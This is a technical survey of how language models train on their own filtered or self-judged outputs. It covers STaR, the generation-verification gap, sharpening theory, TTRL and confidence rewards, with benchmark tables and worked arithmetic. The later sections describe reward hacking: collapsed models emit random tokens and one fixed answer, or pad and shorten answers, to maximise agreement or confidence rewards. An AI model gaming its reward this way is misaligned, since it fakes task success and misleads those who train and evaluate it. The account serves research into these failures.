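In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used known answers to choose which of a model's outputs to train on. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before answering each training question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate reasoning for the next round. The model answered each question once per round, using greedy decoding, so questions it got wrong added no training data, and progress stopped once it solved no new ones. To get past this point, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the reasoning with the hint removed.

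On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to answer directly. The filter checks only the final answer. With five options, a random guess passes one time in five, so some bad reasoning ends up in the training data.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) filtered a model's answers without using the correct ones. They trained the 540-billion-parameter model on the reasoning that led to its most common answer to each question, an idea that *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had proposed as future work. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K and by between four and five points on three other benchmarks.

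The starting score of 74.4% matches the one that *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) lists for a majority vote over 40 samples from PaLM. A single answer scored 56.9%. If training had only taught the model to give its own majority answers, single answers would have improved towards 74.4%, but the majority-vote score would not have changed. Since that score rose by almost eight points, training probably also helped on questions where the majority had been wrong, perhaps because better reasoning carried over from other questions.

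*Beyond Human Data* (2023) returned to external checks. Its method, ReST-EM, drew 32 solutions to each maths problem and 64 to each programming problem from PaLM 2 models, then kept the maths solutions with the right final answer and the programs that passed the tests. Because it draws many samples, a hard problem that the model solves only once in 32 attempts can still supply a training example, whereas STaR's single greedy attempt would usually fail to solve it.

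### The generation-verification gap

When the model is its own judge, the benefit depends on how much better it is at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap(G, V) = J(G filtered by V) − J(G).

G is the model that generates answers, V is the model that judges them, and J is the average quality of the answers, such as accuracy. In bootstrapping, G and V are the same model.

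In their example, the question is how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at 12 dollars an hour. Three of five sampled answers give the correct 10 dollars, so accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong answer that adds an imaginary bonus. Accuracy among the accepted answers is therefore 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points over the original accuracy. Dividing this by the 40 points between the original accuracy and a perfect score gives a relative gap of about 17%.

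A positive gap improves the model only if the answers vary and training closely reproduces the filtered ones. Song and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and found smaller gains at 0.5, which they attribute to less varied answers.

They measured the gap before any training, using 128 answers per question from base models of many sizes. The table gives results for Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K. The model reasoned step by step about each answer before accepting or rejecting it.

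| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.8 | 32.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| 14 | 63.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 32 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| 72 | 74.6 | 3.6 | 21.8 |

The gap in points follows no clear pattern, but the relative gap tends to grow with model size. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute, except in the 14-billion-parameter model, provided the model uses a suitable method to judge answers. When the models instead scored answers from 1 to 10, the rise was smoother, with one dip at 7 billion parameters. The trend was less reliable in models further trained as assistants.

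They conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves, but the result depends on how answers are judged. When answers were judged by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained 4.6 points at one cut-off and lost 6.6 at another. Without ground-truth labels, it would be hard to tell which cut-off to use.

The task affects the gap at least as much as model size does. On trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point, although accuracy ranged from 7% to 41%. A model that can't answer a trivia question usually can't identify the correct answer either, which fits Gwern's remark about the gender of an unknown French noun. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 9% to 26%. Most other models gained almost nothing, which suggests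 they couldn't check a four-by-four grid reliably, even though this only requires looking for repeated numbers.

### Why the gains run out

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, makes errors it can detect on 42%, and makes errors it can't detect on 18%. If the filter removes every detectable error and nothing else, 58 of every 100 answers remain. Of those, 40 are correct, so the precision is 40/58, or 69%.

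If training reproduces the kept answers perfectly, the new model is right 69% of the time and wrong 31%. It can't detect any of its errors, so in the second round the filter accepts everything and the gap is zero. Undetectable errors have grown from 18% to 31% of the answers because the filter removed the detectable ones.

A weaker filter reaches the same limit more slowly. If it catches only half of the detectable errors in each round, accuracy rises from 40% to 51%, 58%, 63% and 66% over four rounds, and then approaches 69%. It can't go higher because the filter never removes the undetectable errors, so the ratio of correct answers to these errors stays at 40 to 18.

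Extra rounds can lower accuracy if the filter rejects correct answers more often than undetectable errors. If it also discards a quarter of the correct answers, accuracy reaches only 62.5% after the first round and falls to 55.6% after the second. The example assumes that the model's judgement stays the same. If training improved it, the limit on accuracy would rise.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap on GSM8K shrank nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On MATH, a harder set of problems, this took about four rounds. With the probability-based method, the gap almost vanished after one round. This method changed accuracy on individual questions much more than step-by-step judging did, often pushing it to an extreme in a single round.

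Over successive rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. The model had become more reliable on some questions while losing rare correct answers to others. When golden labels replaced its own judgement, pass@k at large k did not fall. With the 72-billion-parameter model as judge, pass@k at large k still fell, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers and training then concentrated on them.

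Measuring accuracy alone would have exaggerated the benefit of filtering. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than their original accuracy plus the gap, because they had also learned to put the final answer in the format the benchmark required.

### Sharpening

The theory of sharpening explains how a model can give better first answers without learning new facts. Huang and colleagues, a different group from the one that wrote the 2022 paper, start from a self-reward, any score a model can compute for its own answers. Sharpening means moving probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward. Most of their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the complete answer.

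In the earlier example, three complete answers have probabilities 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and greedy decoding misses the most probable one. If we instead draw ten answers at a temperature of 1 and keep the most probable of them, we keep the 0.40 answer unless it never appears, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A model trained to reproduce the kept answers would therefore give the 0.40 answer more than 99% of the time.

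After training, greedy decoding would also find the answer, because Huang and colleagues prove that it always finds the most probable answer if that answer's probability is above one half. The original weights already determined this answer, and training stored it so nobody has to repeat the search.

The main theorem gives the amount of sampling this takes. It depends on the coverage coefficient,

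C = average over prompts of 1 / P(y* | x),

where y* is the original model's most probable answer to prompt x. In the example, C is 1/0.40, or 2.5. Suppose training uses n prompts and draws N′ · log(2/δ) answers to each. The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the trained model gives y* with probability no higher than 1 − δ. Up to a constant factor, that share is at most

log(M/ρ) / (δn) + C/N′.

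M is the number of different models that training could produce, and ρ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Using more prompts reduces the first term, the error from learning on limited data, and drawing more samples per prompt reduces the second, the error from failing to draw the best answer. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores answers needs a total number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. For a fixed δ, filtering by probability is therefore close to the best such method.

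C can be very large for long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.95, the complete answer has probability 0.95²⁰⁰, and it takes about 28,500 samples on average to draw it once. The requirement is weaker in an extension of the theorem, where answers nearly as probable as the best also count.

The theorem also assumes that the trained model can represent the distribution of the selected answers. In a separate analysis, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on C for some kinds of model, provided the best answer is more probable than the runner-up by a clear margin.

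None of these theoretical results show that the most probable answer is correct. If a model confidently believes something false, sharpening makes it repeat the falsehood more reliably. The experimental evidence linking probability to correctness is mixed. Correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones for every model and task tested. But in Huang and colleagues' comparison of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples beat greedy decoding in only 24 of the 42 combinations.

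One reason is that every additional token lowers an answer's total probability, so the selection favours short answers that leave out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the length, or taking a majority vote, generally worked better.

The researchers then trained two models, each on its own most probable answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy relative to greedy decoding rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic benchmark and 2% on GSM8K. For Mistral-7B on MATH, it rose by 9%, with an uncertainty of more than five points. These are proportional increases, not percentage points. They show that a model can retain gains from the search through training, but they probably overstate the typical gain because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, on combinations of model and benchmark where selection had already looked promising.

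### Self-Verified Distillation

In May 2026, Lee and Liang tested a much more elaborate form of self-judgement on Qwen3 models that had already been through extensive training in reasoning. Their procedure uses questions without answers:

1. Sample up to eight solutions to each question, with the same settings as in their unfiltered training.
2. Show the model a solution without its question and have it guess the question. The model then compares its guess with the original, which catches solutions to the wrong problem.
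3. Have the model look for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
4. Have it judge whether the solution is complete and correct.
5. Repeat each of the three checks up to five times, and reject the solution if any verdict is negative.
6. Fine-tune the model on the first accepted solution to each question.

With five repeats, a solution needs fifteen positive verdicts. If each verdict independently had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution, only 46% of correct solutions would survive. Repetition is good at removing errors that the model notices some of the time, but an error it never notices will pass all fifteen verdicts.

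The table gives pass@1 for Qwen3-4B. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of one, four or eight solutions per question with one, three or five repeats. The last column is the average over all nine.

| Benchmark | Original | No filter | Eight solutions, five repeats | Average of nine filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| HMMT 2025 (maths) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
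| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 55.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 | 47.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 | 40.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points in maths is the sum of the gains on two benchmarks, which average 8.4 points. The setting with eight solutions and five repeats beat unfiltered training by an average of 6.0 points in maths, 2.3 in science and 5.8 in code. Averaged over all nine settings, filtering was ahead by 1.6 points in maths, 0.4 in science and 3.9 in code.

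The case for filtering is therefore strongest in code, where unfiltered training did harm. In maths, much of filtering's advantage depends on one setting. The choice of setting isn't arbitrary, because it also did best on separate validation problems in maths and code. However, reducing the repeats from five to three lowered the AIME score from 69.3% to 61.0%, and a drop that large suggests a good deal of noise.

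Replacing all three checks with a single question about whether the solution was correct, also repeated five times, reduced the average maths gain from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Training on every accepted solution instead of one per question had the same effect, possibly because questions with many accepted solutions then made up too much of the data.

Lee and Liang also ran the checks at test time on the original 4-billion-parameter model, without training it. This took up to 168 model calls per problem and scored 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT. The trained model did slightly better with one call per problem. Training thus captured most of the benefit of the checks, as the sharpening theory predicts. Models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters also improved, though the smallest generally gained less. The experiment covers a single round, so it doesn't show how soon the gains would run out.

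### Launching games as an external check

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (July 2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues reported a loop that was still improving in its third round. The task was to turn a one-paragraph brief into a complete project for the Godot video game engine. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects, so the loop did not start from the model's own outputs alone.

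In each round, the model wrote eight projects for every training brief, at a temperature of 0.7. A program then tried to launch each one in the engine without a display. A project passed if it contained at least three files and launched without parsing, loading or resource errors. The researchers kept up to two passing projects per brief, added them to the reference projects, and fine-tuned the original Qwen model on the combined set.

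They measured the results on 25 briefs from four types of game that were absent from the training data.

| Model | Projects that launch (%) | Briefs with at least one launch in 32 attempts (%) | Projects that launch and follow the brief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8 | 84 | 5.0 |
| Round 1 | 13.6 | 88 | 7.4 |
| Round 2 | 30.9 | 100 | 12.4 |
| Round 3 | 42.2 | 100 | 14.4 |

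Three repeats of the training with different random seeds gave similar results, averaging 43.7% in the third round.

To test whether the filter was responsible, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a weaker check that only opened the project and ignored parsing errors. This check accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of those could launch cleanly. Training on the same number of projects chosen this way gave a launch rate of 8.6%, no better than before the round. When they instead added duplicates of the reference projects, the launch rate fell to 5.6%.

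An exact filter can keep removing errors after self-judgement no longer can. In the idealised arithmetic of the saturation example, it would produce a perfect model in one round. Real training moves the model only part of the way there, especially on new types of game, so the next round still has errors to filter out.

The better model also solves more of the training briefs. The accepted projects covered 48 of the 111 briefs in the first round, 77 in the second and 101 in the third. Their quality seems to have improved too. When the researchers trained on the same number of projects as in the first round but took them from a later model, the launch rate was 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

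The launch test accurately checks whether a project launches, but it doesn't check whether the project follows its brief. The last column of the table uses verdicts from a separate judge that read the brief and the code. These verdicts weren't used in training. Among projects that launched, the share that also followed their brief fell from 57% before the loop to 34% after three rounds. The third round raised the launch rate by 11 points, but the share of projects that both launched and followed the brief rose by only two. The judge's figures are rough because it accepted only 19 of 25 reference projects, but the pattern matches the saturation example, in which errors that the filter can't detect make up a growing share of the output.

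The gains also look more like sharpening than new abilities, since training made the model far more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. On four briefs, the model trained only on reference projects produced no working project in 32 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues drew 512 more attempts for each brief, it succeeded on all four, between 3 and 23 times each. The third-round model succeeded 6 to 25 times on each brief in 32 attempts.

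### What wrong answers in the training data cost

To measure the effect of precision directly, Zhou and colleagues used introductory programming problems, where hidden tests check whether a solution is correct. They trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 1,300 of its own solutions and varied only the share that passed every test.

| Correct solutions in the training set | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
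| Gain in pass@1 (points) | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision, so half as many correct solutions produce half the improvement. The loss should accumulate over several rounds, because a model that improves less in one round produces fewer correct solutions for the next. This is an inference, since Zhou and colleagues did not run several rounds at reduced precision. With a filter that accepted only fully correct solutions, a second round added 2.6 points, and the number of training problems with at least one correct solution rose from 527 to 660.

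Throwing away correct solutions did far less harm than keeping wrong ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem, while keeping the training set the same size, changed pass@1 by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong solutions lowered it by 1.6 points. A strict filter is therefore a good choice as long as enough solutions survive. Performance can suffer when too few do. In Lee and Liang's maths results, with only one solution per question, increasing the repeats from one to five lowered the AIME score from 63.7% to 60.3%.

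More sampling makes up for a strict filter but not for a loose one. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.6 points when solutions had to pass every test. It made no clear difference when the filter instead accepted solutions that passed at least half of the tests but not all.

This advice may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the verdict becomes a reward. Rejecting a correct solution then trains the model away from it, rather than just leaving it out of the training data. Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by reversing a quarter of the verdicts on correct solutions, and then a quarter of those on wrong ones. By the true tests, 61% of the model's attempts on the training problems were correct in the first case and 63% in the second, compared with 70% when every verdict was accurate. On new problems, the difference between the two kinds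 of error was too uncertain to say which did more harm.

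## Rewarding agreement or confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version, first converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

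Suppose five of eight answers receive a reward of 1 and three receive 0. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each of the five gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the three about −1.29. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

The reward usually comes from a known answer or from running a program. An intrinsic reward comes only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, so each training step is a round of bootstrapping. Gwern predicted that bootstrapping works only once. Because a run has hundreds of steps, these experiments test that prediction over many more rounds than the filtering experiments did.

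### Agreement with the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward agreement. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question:

1. Sample 64 answers, at a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0 depending on the model.
2. Take the majority vote.
3. Give each answer the reward r = 1 if its final answer matches the majority's, and r = 0 otherwise.
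4. Update the model on 32 of the answers.

The next time the question comes up, a new vote over the updated model's answers sets the label, so labels can change during training. The table gives pass@1 before and after TTRL, with a separate run for each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
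| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (without long reasoning) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The maths gains are large, and on MATH-500 Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost as well as it did when trained on the true answers to the same questions. Part of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B originally scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle level, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After TTRL they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct, which suggests that the model had learned to finish and state its answer.

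The trained models also beat the original models' majority votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model scored 50.8%, while single answers from the trained model scored 68.1%. (The paper making this comparison labels the benchmark AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues report the 68.1% score for AMC.) As with PaLM in 2022, training on some questions must have helped with others that the original majority vote got wrong.

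TTRL also worked on AIME, where the first majority votes were right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues explain that most samples can get the correct reward even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and makes up 17% of the samples, and the correct answer makes up 5%. Those 22% get the wrong reward, but the other 78% are wrong answers that correctly get no reward. Averaged over the benchmark, 92% of the rewards were right at the start.

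That figure overstates how well the method works. The model initially solved about 13% of the AIME questions, so a reward of zero for every answer would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The few errors also matter most, because they reward a wrong answer and penalise the correct one.

### Confidence

A confidence reward doesn't compare final answers, so it also works for tasks where majority voting doesn't. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compare four confidence rewards against majority voting in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* In the formulas below, the answer has n tokens, pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t, and Pₜ is its distribution over possible tokens at that position.

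| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) Σ log pₜ |
| Negative entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(Pₜ) |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ Pₜ) |

H is entropy and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from random guessing. The first two rewards depend on which tokens the model wrote, while the last two depend on how concentrated its predictions were at each step, regardless of which token it drew.

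### How an early lead grows

He and colleagues derive what a majority reward does to a single question. Let p be the share of the model's answers that match the majority, and let p′ be that share after the update. A standard form of reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old model. The expected reward is p′, so the quantity to maximise is

p′ − b · [p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))].

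The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old models, and b is the strength of the pull towards the old one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/b,

and solving for p′ gives

p′ = p·e^(1/b) / (p·e^(1/b) + 1 − p).

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/b). With p = 0.40 and b = 1, the numerator is 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087 and the denominator is 1.687, so the share rises to 0.64. The next two updates raise it to 0.83 and then 0.93.

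The formula doesn't contain the correct answer. Suppose the majority answer is wrong, and the correct one comes second with 35% of the samples.

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Second answer (correct) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The wrong answer started with a lead of only five points, yet after three updates the correct answer has nearly disappeared. The same updates would have improved the model's accuracy if the correct answer had started with that lead.

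A theorem extends this to training in general, under two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same throughout, and every update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal p′. The majority answer's share then converges to 1, and its distance from 1 eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. In the ideal case that factor is e^(−1/b), or 0.37 for b = 1. The paper's main text states the second assumption more weakly, as any increase at all, but the proof needs the fixed fraction because the share could level off below 1 if the increases kept getting smaller. In the limit, the model produces only solutions that end in the first majority answer, in the same proportions as before, which is sharpening with agreement as the self-reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion, with a proposition that a majority reward drives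 the probability of the most likely answer to 1 whether or not it is correct.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on each of four maths problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. The first assumption is less secure in their main experiments, which used 8 samples per question, because chance can decide a close vote.

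The calculation also assumes that the pull at each update is towards the latest version of the model. If the pull were always towards the original model, the share in the example would stop at 0.64 however long training continued.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct a majority vote when the model itself favours a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from sampling error, where a small sample misrepresents which answer the model favours. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. A vote over 9 samples is right about 27% of the time, and a vote over 65 samples only about 5%, because a larger sample reflects the model's preference for the wrong answer more reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model generally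 can't detect a wrong majority without outside labels, since a decisive vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Their method therefore addresses only sampling error, by updating more cautiously on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

### The rise and fall

The formula describes one question at a time, but over thousands of questions, the easiest way for a model to earn a high reward may be to stop answering them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They developed the same majority reward independently and describe TTRL as equivalent to their method when used on test questions.

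When trained on MATH or old AIME problems, the model matched the best scores of one trained on true answers, and its accuracy on new competitions roughly doubled. When trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, it kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. Its best score was about 75% of the other model's final score. Training on MATH also led to collapse after more than two passes through the data.

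The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote an essentially random string of tokens and then the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree with each other. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. This works, but it means the method needs labeled data again.

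He and colleagues looked for settings that would avoid the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with 8 answers per question and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. The majority reward again matched or exceeded training on true answers early on, and then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied four settings for each of the five rewards, and nearly every run eventually declined. For majority voting, the settings had these effects:

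- **Sampling temperature.** At 0.6 or 0.8, the labels soon became unstable. A temperature of 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak, and 1.0 was the best compromise.
- **Answers per question.** Runs with 32 answers collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220. With 8 or fewer, training stayed stable for a full pass through the data.
- **Updates per batch.** Splitting each batch of 64 into single-item updates caused a collapse within 20 steps, because the rewards came from an older version of the model. One update per batch was the most stable.
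- **Pull towards the reference model.** The default runs had none. Adding one with strength 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. He and colleagues see this as a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. But their test doesn't settle that, because the pull towards the original model had a strength of only 0.005. By the formula, one full update at that strength can multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^200, so the pull hardly restrains the model. A much stronger pull might prevent the collapse, though it would also limit the gains.

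### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

The five rewards failed in different ways, which their formulas mostly explain. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the answers very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Selecting the most probable sample favours short answers for the same reason.

Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but introduces one toward repetition. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, which gives an average log-probability of −0.105. If the model then repeats a phrase for 900 tokens, each with probability 0.999, the average rises to −0.011. The models trained on average log-probability or on negative entropy filled their answers with repetition.

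Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. A majority reward does not depend on how an answer is worded, so it gives no direct incentive for short or repetitive text. Self-certainty was stable under most settings but brought smaller gains. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 delayed the collapse for the other three confidence rewards, while self-certainty did better at 1.0.

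The damage can spread to other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models before and after they collapsed on maths. Those trained on self-certainty or entropy also lost accuracy on code and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but those trained on majority voting barely changed. According to the paper, majority-trained models learn to insert a wrong but consistent final answer and leave most of their reasoning intact. The random text that Shafayat and colleagues observed shows that the reasoning doesn't always survive, so the harm may depend on how long training continues past the peak.

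### Training on one problem at a time

A rising average could mean that the model corrects its mistakes or that it becomes more consistent on problems it already tends to get right. To tell these apart, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems for 100 steps, with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether greedy decoding gave the correct answer.

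In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong. In the other three, two problems went from wrong to correct and one went from correct to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the most confident of the eight samples, which received the highest reward, was usually correct. In the two problems that improved, greedy decoding was wrong at the start but the most confident sample was mostly right, so training moved the model towards it. In the one that got worse, the most confident sample alternated between right and wrong.

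Training on a wrong answer could still help with other problems. The researchers picked six problems on which the most confident sample was mostly wrong, trained on each separately, and tested the model on two problems it had not seen. Its answers to both went from wrong to correct, even as its confidence in the wrong answer to the training problem increased.

The two test problems were the same two on which the model had corrected its answers in the single-problem runs. Its most confident answers to them were already right, so a general shift towards confident answers was enough to produce them. The result shows that sharpening can transfer between problems, but these were favourable cases. The same shift should make the model more certain of its errors on problems where its most confident answers are wrong.

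### Why small datasets avoid the collapse

The size of the training set mattered more than most of the settings. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps of 32 problems. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. In three repeats with different random seeds, no run on 32 problems collapsed and every run on 512 did.

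The paper's explanation is that a small set leads to local overfitting, where the model settles on answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches others. In support, the divergence from the original model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests a further reason. In 600 steps, the model sees each of 32 problems 600 times. Once all eight answers to a problem agree, their advantages are zero and the problem stops changing the weights, so a small set eventually stops training the model. With 16,384 problems, the model sees each one about once, and its eight answers usually still differ. Training then keeps rewarding agreement until the model agrees with itself even on problems it has never seen, which it can do by giving the same answer to everything. He and colleagues don't test this explanation, but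 it fits their observation that agreement on the 32 problems quickly approached 100%.

Test sets are usually small, which helps explain why TTRL looked so stable. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC improved its performance on both AMC and AIME without a collapse, but when the same model was trained on all of DAPO, its performance rose and then fell.

In a harsher test, the researchers chose 32 DAPO problems on which the most common answer was wrong and received more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 steps, none of the voted labels was correct. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved, so the gain can't have come from correct labels. The model may have learned to present its final answer in the expected form. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues gives this explanation for the first gains from confidence rewards. If so, part of the large TTRL gains also comes from better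 presentation rather than better reasoning.

### What the time to collapse reveals

Models differ widely in how long they can train before failing. With a majority reward on DAPO, the base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while for a Qwen model already trained on long worked solutions, more than 80% of the rewards stayed accurate throughout. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the larger Qwen3-4B-Base.

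He and colleagues measure this with the model collapse step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. This happens when nearly all the answers agree and are wrong. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

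The link makes sense if both quantities depend on how often the model's favoured answers are correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and rewarding the majority answer does no harm while the majority is right. To save tokens, the researchers chose settings that bring on the collapse quickly. The seven models failed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, and the whole test used less than a fifth of the tokens full training would have needed.

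The correlation is based on only seven models, three that failed almost at once and four that lasted much longer, so it may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. The measure also requires golden labels, because its definition compares each reward with the true one, although the paper describes it as needing none. Someone without labels would have to infer the collapse from another sign, such as a sudden jump in agreement.

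### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Most remedies adjust how much weight the model's own votes carry. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole distribution of answers and penalises overconfident answers and questions with little agreement. Co-rewarding compares answers across reworded versions of a question, or takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the reinforcement of errors but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

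Another attempt looks inside the model. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SpeCal*, keep the majority reward but change how strongly each answer affects the weights:

1. For each of eight answers to a question, average the model's internal activations over all the tokens, at eight layers, to get one vector per answer.
2. Measure how far the eight vectors spread out and over how many directions. Eight vectors can vary around their average in at most seven directions.
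3. Give the question more weight if the spread is large and covers a moderate number of directions.
4. Within the question, give more weight to an answer if its difference from the others lies along directions in which the others also vary.

The third step multiplies the spread by exp(−(η − 0.45)²/(2 · 0.25²)), where η is the effective number of directions divided by seven. If the answers vary equally in three directions, η is 0.43 and the factor is almost 1. The factor falls to 0.47 if they vary in only one direction and to 0.09 if they vary equally in all seven. The idea is that there is little to compare when answers hardly differ, and no shared reasoning to learn from when they scatter in every direction.

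The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, over three runs.

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 37.7 |
| Negative entropy | 37.2 | 22.4 |
| Self-certainty | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Majority voting (TTRL) | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| Majority voting with SpeCal | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| True answers | 46.7 | 51.1 |

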